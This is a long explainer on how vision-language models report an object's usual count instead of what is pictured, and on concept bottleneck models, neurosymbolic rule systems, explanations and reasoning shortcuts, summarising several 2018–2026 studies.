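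In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make side views of well-known animals and then add a leg to each. They discarded unclear pictures by hand, which left 91 animals (23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five). They asked five models "How many legs does this animal have?" and "Count the legs of this animal", neither of which names the animal or hints at an answer. Three of the models can reason at length before answering (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini), and two answered directly (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7).

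In a preliminary check with unedited pictures, all five models got everything right. When the animals had an added leg, the models were right 2.12% of the time on average. They gave the animal's usual number of legs in 94.14% of all answers, which is about 96% of their errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the usual number every time. GPT-5 and Grok-4, which the team added later, got 4.76% and 2.56% right.

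The pictures weren't hard for people. Those who saw them for two seconds gave the right answer for 93.75% of the edited animals, and a fifth of a second was enough to get 50% right. Vo and colleagues also showed the models the original and edited pictures side by side and asked whether the two animals had the same number of legs. The models correctly answered "no" in 11.76% of cases, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

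Telling the models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then state the number raised accuracy only from 2.12% to 2.80%. The team also gave the models correctly labelled examples, one with four legs and one with five, and a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs. This raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from under 10% to 61%, but o4-mini's only from near zero to 8%. In some replies, o4-mini disputed the examples' labels.

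### A spider with four legs

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test on newer models. Their dataset has 554 pairs of pictures, each with an ordinary picture and an edited copy that differs in one count. It covers 379 subjects in 17 categories, and the edited pictures include a giraffe with five heads, a car with six wheels and a spider with four legs. Each question came with four options, which by the dataset's rules would be four, six, eight and nine for the spider.

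Across 16 models, average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the edited ones. The majority vote of 25 people who had passed a short screening test was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the edited ones. The models gave the usual count for 39.1% of the edited pictures, which accounts for 77% of their errors. If the models had only been bad at counting, their errors should have been spread over the other options as well.

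The models did worst on bugs, counting correctly in 20% of the edited pictures and giving the usual count in 73%. For houses and similar subjects, the figures were 82% and 9%. Larger counts probably explain part of the gap, since accuracy on edited pictures fell to 20% when there were seven or more things to count. The models also gave the usual count more often when the edit had removed something, as with a spider that has lost four legs (64–67% of cases), than when it had added something (22–36%).

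The two studies differ in their subjects, question formats and models, and Vo and colleagues used only animals for the 2% figure. The rise from 2% to 49.5% is therefore not a measure of progress between them.

The choice of models also limits what we can conclude from the newer figures. Fourteen of the sixteen are open-weight models from the Qwen and Gemma families, none with more than 32 billion parameters. The other two are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Alzahrani and colleagues turned reasoning off except in one side experiment. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but got only 47.5% of the edited ones right. The best result on edited pictures was 64.6%, from Gemma-4-31B. The strongest models of late 2026 may well do better, especially if they reason first.

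It is uncertain how much reasoning would help. In the side experiment, switching on reasoning in four open-weight models added 3.8 points on the edited pictures. Vo and colleagues found that, over a mix of subjects, accuracy rose with the length of reasoning to a peak of about 40%, then fell as the reasoning got longer still. A model that can reason doesn't always do so; o3 used no reasoning for 36% of the questions.

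### Recognising the animal first

Several of these experiments suggest that the models recognise the subject and then give the count that is usual for it. Alzahrani and colleagues made the subject harder to recognise by blurring everything in the edited pictures except the parts to be counted, and average accuracy rose by 4.3 points. It rose by the same amount when they warned the models that some images were digitally altered and told them to count only what they saw. The warning made almost no difference to people, who were already counting. The models' accuracy didn't depend on whether the question mentioned a "parrot" or just an "animal", so they must have been getting the kind of animal from the picture.

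Vo and colleagues saw a larger effect when they removed the backgrounds. Accuracy across all their subjects, which also included logos, flags and game boards, rose from 17% to 38%. Some of that gain may have nothing to do with recognition, since things are easier to count when a picture has less in it.

The right count seems to be partly available inside the models. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision component of a small model, LLaVA-OneVision, to tell five-legged mammals from four-legged ones. The classifier was right 95% of the time, and still 89% of the time when it worked from the last layer of the language component, just before the answer. Yet the full model did no better than chance, and it answered "4" for more than 99% of the five-legged animals.

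This is good evidence that the model encodes a difference between the two kinds of picture. It is slightly weaker evidence that the difference is the number of legs, because if the five-legged pictures went through an extra round of editing, as in the main experiment, the classifier could have picked up traces of the edit. The small model also counted poorly in general. It got only 66% when telling four plain rectangles from five, a task where it had no usual answer to rely on.

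Alzahrani and colleagues looked instead at attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the picture contributes to the model's answer. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the counted parts received 35% more attention when the answer was right than when it was wrong. The team then raised those weights in all 14 open-weight models. Accuracy improved by 3.3 points on average, even though they had picked the best of twelve settings for each model. The models had evidently not been using some of the useful evidence, but a gain that small leaves most of the failures unexplained.

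### What "eight legs" is worth after "spider"

Neither team asked a model to justify a label, so applying their counting results to explanations is an inference. If a model recognises a spider and infers "eight legs" from that, using the legs to justify the label is circular. A concept layer can have the same problem if a vision-language model supplies the concept labels used to train it.

The figures for bugs show roughly how much someone who can't see the legs can learn from a model's leg count. A report is evidence for a claim to the extent that it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The models reported the usual leg count for 73% of the edited bugs, where it was false. Even if they reported it for every ordinary bug, they would be only about 1.4 times as likely to report the usual count when it was right as when it was wrong. For houses, they reported the usual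 chimney count for just 9% of the edited pictures, so the ratio could be as high as 11. A model's chimney count can therefore be decent evidence, but its leg count mostly reflects what kind of bug it took the picture to show.

Some much smaller models did far better on the animals with an added leg. Moondream-2B, which has 2 billion parameters, got 74% of them right. Its counting function outputs a list of coordinates, one for each thing it finds, and Vo and colleagues took the length of the list as its answer. Molmo-72B can also mark points on a picture but doesn't always do so. It was right 49% of the time overall and 90% of the time when it marked points.

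Telling the larger models to locate each leg before counting had barely helped. They could still give the usual number of legs regardless of what they had located, whereas Moondream's answer is always the number of points on its list. Some of those points will be in the wrong place, and a user can see which ones by drawing them on the picture.

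## Concept layers and rules that the decision passes through

A concept bottleneck model computes its label from concept scores alone, so editing those scores can change the label, just as editing Moondream's list of points would change its count. If the model outputs "spider" and shows a high score for "eight legs", that score was at least an input to the decision, unlike the phrases in Hendricks and colleagues' sentences about birds.

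### From picture to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write the design as

y = f(g(x))

Here x is the picture, the encoder g turns it into a list of concept scores, and the predictor f turns those scores into the label y. Researchers had built systems like this for faces and animals by 2009, but ordinary networks soon became more accurate. Koh's team found a simple way to convert a modern network into one of these systems. They resize one of its layers to have one neuron per concept, and they add a term to the training loss that pushes each neuron towards the value of its concept. Only the training pictures need concept labels.

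Suppose that g gives a picture 0.9 for "eight legs" and 0.1 for "wings". Suppose also that f is a weighted sum, with a weight of +4 for eight legs, −3 for wings, and a constant (the bias) of −1.5. The score for "spider" is then

4 × 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 − 1.5 = 1.8

The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−score), turns this score into a probability of about 0.86. If a user counts six legs in the picture and sets "eight legs" to 0, the score falls to −1.8 and the probability to about 0.14.

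The sum also shows each concept's contribution, which is +3.6 for legs and −0.3 for wings. The contribution from wings is small because the encoder found almost no sign of them, but their absence is still part of why the model outputs "spider". If the user set "wings" to 1, the score would be −0.9 and the probability 0.29, so the label would change.

Koh and colleagues emphasise that such an edit changes a score inside the model, not anything in the world. A concept can therefore be useful without causing the label, as in their example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Similarly, a high score for "eight legs" can make the model output "spider", even though having eight legs doesn't make an animal a spider.

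They also trained a "multitask" network, which predicts the concepts and the label side by side from the same internal features. Its output could look just like a bottleneck model's, with "spider" next to "eight legs: 0.9". But editing the leg score would not change the label, because the label isn't computed from it.

### Three ways to train it

In independent training, g learns from pictures with concept labels, and f learns from the true concept values. The two parts first meet when the model is in use. In sequential training, g learns first, and f then learns from g's imperfect scores. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

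label loss + λ × concept loss

where λ sets how much the concepts count. As λ approaches zero, this becomes an ordinary network with a narrow layer in the middle.

Koh and colleagues compared these methods on two tasks. One was grading arthritis from 0 to 3 in knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other used 112 concepts, such as wing colour, and the same pictures of 200 bird species that Hendricks and colleagues used.

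| Model | Typical error in knee grade | Birds given the wrong species | Bird concepts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Multitask | 0.425 | 16.2% | not given |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

For the ordinary network, the last column shows how often a simple classifier was wrong when predicting the concepts from the network's internal layers.

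On the knee task, adding the concept layer did not increase error, and the sequential model matched the ordinary network with only about a quarter of the training data. This is probably largely because radiologists use those same concepts when they assign the grade. On the bird task, the bottleneck models' error rates were 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points higher than the ordinary network's.

Later papers disagree about sequential training. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write that joint training gives the best labels, independent training gives the best concepts, and sequential training combines the drawbacks of both. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) calls sequential training a compromise, because f learns from the kind of imperfect scores it will receive in use. The second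 view fits the 2020 results better. Sequential and independent training produce g in the same way, so their concepts are equally accurate, and on the knee task the sequential model was as good as the joint one.

The bottleneck models also made fewer errors when the backgrounds changed. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photos and, for training, put each species on its own kind of background. They then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misclassified 48% to 50%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appeared against many backgrounds in training and was harder to confuse with any one of them.

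### Correcting a concept

Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, illustrate a correction with a model that uses six concepts to tell two species of sparrow apart. The encoder misses the bird's striped chest, so the label is wrong. The user switches "striped chest" on, and f runs again with the new value and gives the correct label. To make this correction, the user needs to recognise a striped chest but doesn't need to know the species.

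To measure how much such corrections could help, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with their true values. On the knee data, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. On the bird data, they had to correct several groups of concepts to get a large gain, partly because they corrected them in random order. Independent models gained the most, because their f had learned from true values. One joint model with a low λ became slightly worse when corrected, because its scores no longer matched the concepts well. Corrections also helped less when f was a plain weighted sum than when it was a small network, and the team could not explain why.

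The bird results are optimistic, as the paper acknowledges, because the simulated user never makes a mistake and the "true" values describe species, not individual birds. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the concept "black wings", even one whose wings are another color. The team corrected only concepts visible in the picture, but each correction still supplied the usual value for the species.

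### Rules in place of weights

Training sets the weights +4 and −3, and no one needs to be able to explain their values. In a neurosymbolic system, a person can write f as rules instead. The network supplies a probability for each symbol, such as "eight legs", and an inference layer infers the label from those probabilities and a body of knowledge K.

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the probabilistic version. An assignment sets each symbol to true or false. A label's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all assignments consistent with that label according to K, rescaled if necessary so that the labels' probabilities add up to 1.

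Let K be "an animal is a spider if and only if it has eight legs and is wingless", and let the network give each symbol a probability of 0.9. If the two are independent, the four assignments are:

| Eight legs | Wingless | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | spider |
| true | false | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | not a spider |
| false | true | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | not a spider |
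| false | false | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | not a spider |

Only the first assignment makes the animal a spider, so the answer is 0.81. If two assignments made it a spider under K, the answer would be the sum of their probabilities.

Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that the network's uncertainty about the legs is independent of its uncertainty about the wings. But if the picture is blurred, the network may well be wrong about both. Without the assumption, the probability of "spider" could be anything from 0.8 to 0.9, so the assumption hardly matters here. It matters more for a rule that needs ten symbols at 0.9 each, where multiplying gives 0.35 but the true probability could be anything from 0 to 0.9. Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, point out that independence is a modelling choice, and that other systems represent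 how the symbols depend on each other.

If the user corrects "eight legs" to false, the probability of "spider" drops to exactly zero, whereas the weighted model still gave 0.14. Proponents call this property validity, meaning that the system can't output a label that conflicts with K. Validity is valuable when K is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian". It is less clearly useful for spiders, because this K also rules out any spider that has lost a leg.

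### DeepProbLog

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known system of this kind. The system extends ProbLog, a programming language in which each basic fact can have a probability, by letting a network supply some of those probabilities. To answer "is this a spider?", the program first collects the rules and facts that the answer depends on, running the network whenever a rule needs a symbol from the picture. It then rewrites them as one logical formula and compiles the formula into a diagram of "and" and "or" nodes. Finally, it works through the diagram from the bottom, multiplying at each "and" and adding at each "or".

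The same diagram allows training without labels for the symbols. In the paper's example, a player flips two coins and draws a ball, and wins if the ball is red or at least one coin shows heads. The network receives pictures of the coins, but the only label is whether the player won. Suppose the network gives the first coin a 0.9 probability of heads and the second 0.2, and a red ball has a probability of 0.5. The probability of winning is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.96. The program also computes how fast this figure would change with each coin's probability of heads: 0.4 for the first coin and 0.05 for the second. Training uses these rates, which follow from the rule for winning, to adjust the network's weights, and the network gradually learns to tell heads from tails.

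In another task, the network learned to read handwritten digits from pairs of pictures labelled only with the sum of the two digits. The program could then add numbers with several digits without further training, because it already contained the rules for addition. Training on sums alone saves much labelling, but the network can learn to use a symbol with a meaning that nobody intended.

Some neurosymbolic systems don't use rules to make the decision. The *semantic loss*, which Marconato and colleagues also describe, uses K only during training, as a penalty on outputs that break the rules. After training, the network outputs the label directly. Prediction therefore takes little compute, but there is no general guarantee that the predictions obey K, and any derivation printed next to the label would be added after the decision was made.

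### What the inference costs

Two symbols have four possible assignments, but the 112 bird concepts have 2^112, or about 5 × 10^33. DeepProbLog's compiled diagrams avoid going through them one by one. This works well for many sets of rules, but for others the diagram grows exponentially. The underlying counting problem is #P-hard, so no known method solves every case efficiently, and training may have to solve it again for each example.

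Marra and colleagues describe several ways to reduce the computation. Some methods sample assignments instead of adding up all of them. Others keep an upper and a lower bound on the answer and narrow the gap until time runs out or the answer is precise enough. For example, if the probability of "spider" is at least 0.7, no other label can be more probable, so the computation can stop. KLay rearranges the diagrams so that graphics processors can evaluate them in parallel. A-NeSI trains a network to approximate the inference, which answers repeated queries quickly. However, the label then comes from the approximation, so a trace through the rules no longer describes exactly how the system computed it.

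The group rejects the blanket claim that symbolic methods can't scale. The spider rule gives their view a little support, because it needs only two symbols no matter how many others the system has.

### "Why?" and "why not a beetle?"

A system with explicit rules can explain a classification by printing its derivation: the picture shows eight legs (0.9) and no wings (0.9), an animal with eight legs and no wings is a spider, so this is a spider (0.81). A sufficient reason would contain only the feature values. The derivation also includes the rule that connects these values to the label, which Doran and colleagues did not want users to have to supply themselves.

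Logicians call the smallest set of rules and facts from which a conclusion follows a "justification". A justification doesn't show that the rules or facts are true. In an example from *Rethinking Explanations* (Mahmood, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), Alice's hiring follows from five statements: she is qualified, she publishes in machine learning, machine learning is part of AI, anyone who publishes in AI is an AI expert, and the company hires qualified AI experts. If any of the five is missing, the conclusion no longer follows. *Explainable Answer-set Programming* (2023) lists tools that produce similar explanations for another family of rule languages. Some draw a graph of the reasons for a conclusion, and some can also explain why a conclusion is absent.

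One way to explain why Bob was not hired is to find the smallest addition to the facts about him that would have got him hired. He is qualified but publishes in pure mathematics, so publishing or working in machine learning would have been enough. Mahmood and colleagues argue that separate answers to "why Alice?" and "why not Bob?" may have nothing in common and leave the user to compare them. They therefore look for explanations for Alice and Bob that share as much as possible.

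Bob could publish in machine learning as well as mathematics, but an animal with eight legs can't also have six, so making it a beetle requires withdrawing facts as well as adding them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) connects both "why?" and "why not?" questions to contradictions, which suggests a method. Suppose that K also states that beetles have wings and six legs, and that the animal is a beetle. "Eight legs" and "wingless" each contradict the assumption that it is a beetle, so either is a complete answer to "why not a beetle?" If the user asks what would have to be different for it to be a beetle, the answer is both the legs and the wings, because changing only one leaves the other contradiction in place.

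A user can also answer the question using a bottleneck model with weights, by comparing how much each concept contributed to "spider" and to "beetle". But the comparison gives amounts, and the user has to judge which of them were decisive.

Explicit rules can also be used to answer questions about the classes themselves, without reference to any picture. Geibinger and colleagues define a "minimal separator" as the shortest statement that is true of everything in one class and false of everything in another. Under these rules, "it has eight legs" would be a minimal separator for spiders and beetles.

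### What an ontology adds

An ontology arranges classes in a hierarchy and records how they are related. Medicine has large ones, such as SNOMED CT. A small one for Miller's program could record that spiders and scorpions are arachnids, that arachnids have eight legs, and that arachnids and insects are arthropods but octopuses are not. The program could then answer "is it an insect?" even though the network has no label for insects. It could also answer the octopus question with a fact about octopuses.

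A hierarchy also lets a classifier give a broader answer when the evidence is weak. Bennetot, Laurent and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Explainable Neural-Symbolic Visual Reasoning*, discuss a captioning system that might label anyone on a park bench "senior", because many of the older people in its training pictures were sitting on benches. They propose showing it the pictures with the person masked out, and penalising it unless it gives "man", "teenager", "boy" and "senior" the same probability. When the picture doesn't show which of these labels applies, the system should output "person". An arthropod classifier could similarly output "arachnid" when the back half of the animal is out of view.

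Bennetot and colleagues also recognise the weakness in Doran's design, where the reasoner's derivation need not match what the network did. They consider having the reasoner derive the label from the features instead. The explanation then matches the reasoning, but the system no longer uses the label that the network would have produced by itself, and the explanation still omits why the network detected those features. They prefer to extract rules from one network and use them to train another, but they leave the testing for later.

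### Where the concepts come from

Koh's models needed people to label the concepts in the training pictures, which is expensive. Many recent systems use pretrained models instead. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the "label-free" method, in which a language model writes a list of concepts and a filter removes the unsuitable ones. CLIP then scores how well each concept fits each picture by turning both into lists of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are. A new concept layer on top of an already trained image network learns to reproduce those scores, while the network stays unchanged. Finally, a predictor learns to compute each label from a few concepts.

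The same paper warns that these concept scores are only as reliable as CLIP. "Eight legs" seems an especially risky concept to score this way, because vision-language models often miscount legs.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, distinguish methods by where their concepts come from. The label-free method used GPT-3 and the class names, so its concepts reflect what people write about a class, such as spiders. Other methods start from the pictures. One uses an object detector to find the regions that show each concept. Another splits CLIP's internal numbers into recurring features and then looks for a name for each. Starting from the class names lets an expert choose the concepts, such as the cell features that a haematologist looks for. Concepts taken from the pictures are more likely to be visible, but this approach excludes abstract ones.

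In many concept layers fitted to a finished network, both g's last step and f are weighted sums. Two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one, so the named layer between them may add nothing to the computation. Tapli's team inserts a nonlinear step to prevent this.

### Accuracy in 2026

How much accuracy a concept layer costs depends on the task and on the network underneath.

| Task | Source | Right without a concept layer | Right with one |
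|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species, joint training | Koh and colleagues | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, older network (ResNet) | Tapli and colleagues | 91.3% | 85.5% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, newer network (Perception Encoder) | Tapli and colleagues | 96.6% | 96.1% |
| Kinds of place (Places365), older network | Tapli and colleagues | 47.3% | 35.4% |
| News articles with pictures | Moreau and colleagues | 98.5% | 98.1% |

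With a strong image network, adding a concept layer now causes almost no loss of accuracy on ImageNet classes. Part of the improvement comes from the model that supplies the concept scores. When Tapli's team kept the older network but took the scores from a different vision-language model, SigLIP, accuracy rose from 85.5% to 90.1%. The news system got its concepts from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and its scores from CLIP and a text model. The loss is larger for places, where the older network loses about a quarter of its accuracy.

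With the best combination for each dataset, Tapli and colleagues reached 86.7% accuracy on the bird dataset and 81.6% on the full ImageNet, compared with 74.3% and 72.0% for the original label-free method. Another earlier model, LaBo, still leads on ImageNet with 84.0%. These figures measure only how often the label is correct, and a model can get the label right with a concept layer that makes no sense.

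### Concept layers in language models

Language models need many more concepts, and a single number may be too little to represent one. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that represent each concept by a list of numbers, which can capture shades of meaning. The survey adds that a strict bottleneck may discard useful information that none of its concepts covers.

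*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example so far, Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It has a vocabulary of more than 33,000 named concepts. An automatic pipeline, Atlas, derived them from millions of documents and labelled the training text passage by passage. In a small blind test, people rated how well different names fitted the words associated with a concept. Atlas's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50.

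Just before the model chooses a word, a concept module splits its internal state h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The first part is a weighted sum of the named concepts, the second is a weighted sum of a much larger set of unnamed features, and the residual is what remains. Each possible word's score is a weighted sum over h, so it splits exactly into the same three parts. The first part of the score splits further into a contribution from each named concept.

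The three parts add up to h exactly because the residual is defined as the difference between h and the other two. They would do so even if the named concepts were useless. It matters more that the team randomly removed the residual during training, so that the model would learn to choose words without relying on it. Steerling-8B is still not a strict bottleneck, because it can use the features without names. How much of a decision its named concepts explain depends on how large their part is.

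Madsen and colleagues report that the concept module makes up 4% of the model's parameters and lowers performance only slightly, and that the drop doesn't grow as models get larger. On average, Steerling-8B scores within about 10% of open models of similar size trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This is good evidence that a concept layer can work at that size, but it doesn't show how the method would do in the strongest models of 2026, which are far more capable.

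### Inspection and its limits

Proponents claim that users can inspect and correct every step from the concepts to the label. Marra and colleagues write that users can trace which symbols led to a prediction and how, fix the errors they find, and possibly use those corrections to train the system not to repeat them. Marconato and colleagues add that users can reuse the concepts in new tasks if the concepts mean what their names suggest.

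For a strict bottleneck or a rule-based predictor, the claim is correct about the computation. Whether a person can use it depends on how much there is to inspect. A person could not realistically check 112 concepts for every bird, or 33,000 for every word. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts to avoid overloading users, citing earlier work suggesting that people find large numbers of concepts impractical.

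The trace also begins at the concepts. Marra and colleagues acknowledge that it is faithful to the symbolic computation but doesn't explain how the network arrived at its symbols. If the user asks how the model arrived at eight legs, as in Miller's dialogue, a bottleneck model can only give its score for "eight legs", such as 0.9, unless another component links that score to places in the picture.

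## When a named concept means something else to the system

When a classifier shows "eight legs: 0.9" next to a picture, the number is the output of a neuron that a programmer named "eight legs". The number would be the same if the programmer had named the neuron "striped chest". A person who reads the label takes the number to be about legs, but something other than the name has to make the output mean that the animal has eight legs.

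### The parrot and the dictionary

Some philosophers locate the meaning of a word in its role in inference: what follows from claims that use it, what those claims follow from and what they rule out. Robert Brandom illustrates this with a parrot trained to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person, but a person also knows that a red thing is coloured and isn't green, and can cite the fact that it's red as a reason for believing something else. The parrot can do none of this, so on Brandom's view it doesn't have the concept of red.

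The other place is the link between the word and the things it stands for. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called the problem of making this link the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in Chinese. Every entry leads to more entries, so the learner finds out how the symbols are related but never what they stand for. Harnad proposed to ground a few elementary symbols in a learned ability to pick things out by their appearance, and to build the rest from those. Anyone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the description "a horse with stripes". He thought neural networks were a natural candidate for learning the elementary symbols.

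A concept neuron without rules is like the parrot. It may respond reliably to legs, but nothing follows from its response. An ontology without a network is like the dictionary. It can record that spiders are arachnids and that arachnids have eight legs, but it can't find a leg in a picture. A neurosymbolic system seems to have both abilities, because the rules give "eight legs" a role in inference and the network links it to pictures. (Brandom also counts the circumstances in which it is right to apply a word as part of its meaning, so he and Harnad disagree less here than it may seem.) But the network often learns to link concepts to pictures only through the rules.

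### What rules leave open

Under one rule, an animal is a spider if and only if it has eight legs and is wingless. If a network swaps the two symbols, so that "eight legs" responds to missing wings and "wingless" responds to eight legs, every label stays the same and each derivation is still valid, because the rule treats the two symbols alike. Adding more rules would relate the symbols in more ways, but it couldn't show that one of them responds to the wrong thing in the picture, because rules only relate symbols to other symbols.

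Marra and colleagues give an extreme case. A network receives three pictures of handwritten digits, and the only requirement is that its labels for the first two add up to its label for the third. It can meet this requirement by labelling every picture 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. The rule of addition is correct and the network never breaks it, but its label "0" means any digit rather than zero.

Rules do help to fix the link when someone has also labelled the pictures. Marconato and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of yes/no concepts. The first rule sets the label to 1 if at least one concept holds and 0 otherwise. The second sets it to twice the first concept plus the second concept, so each of the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 comes from exactly one combination. A network that gets all the labels right under the second rule must have the concepts right. But those labels contain as much information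 as concept labels would, and much more than "spider" and "not a spider" do, and somebody had to look at the pictures to assign them.

### Stopping for the wrong reason

The standard example comes from BDD-OIA, a set of dashboard-camera images for which a system has to decide what a car may do. One rule is to stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network that outputs "red light" whenever it detects a pedestrian will get all of these stops right, because both concepts lead to the same action. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the system gets accurate labels that obey the rules but links the concepts to the wrong things.

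If the car stops for a pedestrian and a passenger asks why, the system will cite a red light. This answer accurately reports the computation, because the symbol "red light" did trigger the rule, but it is false as a description of the road.

The mistake can also cause a wrong decision later. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) gives the hypothetical example of reusing the same concepts in an autonomous ambulance, with an added rule that it may ignore red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on even when there were pedestrians in the road. Formal verification wouldn't necessarily catch this, because a proof that the vehicle always stops for pedestrians only covers the symbol "pedestrian", which may not match actual pedestrians.

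Marconato and colleagues point out that none of this matters to someone who only wants accurate labels that comply with the rules, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the reasons or wants to use the concepts elsewhere.

The definition can be made exact. Let g be the true concept values for a picture, let α be the mapping from the true values to the values the network outputs, and let β be the step from concept values to the label. The mapping α is a reasoning shortcut if

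β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

A network can map pictures to named concepts in a way that gets every label right but some concepts wrong. An ordinary training loss doesn't favour the intended mapping over this one, because both fit the training labels perfectly. More pictures of the same kinds don't help. A network can also mix several mappings, for instance by giving "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each whenever it detects either.

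### Twenty-seven mappings for one spider rule

The spider rule is small enough that we can count its shortcuts by hand. Its two yes/no concepts have four possible combinations, and the network may output any combination that leads to the right label.

| What the animal has | What the network may output | Choices |
|---|---|---|
| Eight legs, no wings | "eight legs, wingless" | 1 |
| Eight legs, wings | anything except "eight legs, wingless" | 3 |
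| Another number of legs, no wings | anything except "eight legs, wingless" | 3 |
| Another number of legs, wings | anything except "eight legs, wingless" | 3 |

That gives 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings that keep every label right. One is the intended mapping, and the other 26 are shortcuts. In general, if M combinations lead to the same label, that label multiplies the count by M to the power M, so the count grows very fast.

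All 27 mappings give the right concepts for a spider, so a user who checked only the explanations for spiders would find "eight legs, wingless" correct every time. The errors show up only in explanations of why other animals aren't spiders. An ant has six legs and no wings, but a network that has swapped the two symbols would output "eight legs, winged" for an ant.

The symbol "eight legs" has the correct value for all four kinds of animal in only four of the 27 mappings. In eight of the mappings, it is true only of spiders. For a system with one of those eight mappings, "it is a spider because it has eight legs" amounts to "it is a spider because it is a spider", even though the rule looks informative and the sentence is true.

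### What the number depends on

The count of 27 assumes that the training pictures include all four combinations of legs and wings. Miller's table has only two, since its spider has eight legs and no wings, while its beetle, bee and fly have six legs and wings. The labels then place no limits on the network's output for the two missing combinations, so each has four choices and the total rises to 1 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 48. Because legs and wings always vary together in such a collection, a network could use a single leg detector for both symbols without making a mistake. It would make one on an ant, which has six legs but no wings.

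Restricting the network reduces the number of possible mappings. If one part of the network received only the legs and another only the wings, and all four combinations occurred in training, only the intended mapping would remain. Marconato and colleagues call this architectural disentanglement. It works well for handwritten digits, which are easy to separate. For a photograph, it requires a way to locate the legs first, which is a good part of the original problem.

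Another approach changes the training objective, for example by adding a penalty when a second network can't redraw the picture from the concepts. This discourages mappings that give an ant and a beetle the same concept values, because the two look different. It doesn't rule out the swap, since the swap loses no information.

Developers can look for shortcuts before they train a system. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that turns the problem into a logical formula and counts the formula's solutions. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2026 method that checks whether any shortcuts exist without counting them. Once a system is trained, its accuracy on familiar kinds of picture won't reveal a shortcut. If there are no concept labels to compare against, developers can train several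 networks and see whether they agree about the concepts.

### How far labels and concepts diverge

A network may not learn a shortcut even when one is possible. To test this in practice, Bortolotti and colleagues trained DeepProbLog, the rule-based system that learned to add digits, on three tasks without concept labels. They scored it by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system finds most of the true cases and raises few false alarms.

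| Task | F1 for labels | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two handwritten digits, both even or both odd | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Finding a pattern in coloured shapes | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Driving decisions in computer-made traffic scenes | 0.80 | 0.49 |

On the first task, the system almost always got the sum right but identified the digits no better than random guessing (about 0.1). It used only about half of the ten digits. On the driving task, the F1 for labels fell from 0.80 to 0.62 after the team switched to the ambulance's rules.

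Bortolotti and colleagues chose these tasks because they provably allow shortcuts, so the figures don't measure how common the problem is in ordinary use. Marconato and colleagues write that this is difficult to gauge. The figures do show that networks readily learn shortcuts when the task allows them, and that a high score for labels can accompany almost any score for concepts.

### Labels, extra tasks and prototypes

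The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training pictures. In the worst case, this means labelling every combination, because a flexible network can fit the labelled ones and get the rest wrong. Labelling only some concepts may achieve very little. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) labelled every 4 and every 9 in the digit task, and DeepProbLog's F1 for concepts was still 0.01. Adding a term that pushes the network to use all the digits evenly, without these labels, also gave 0.01. Using both gave 0.96 in DeepProbLog, but only 0.31 in a system trained with the semantic loss.

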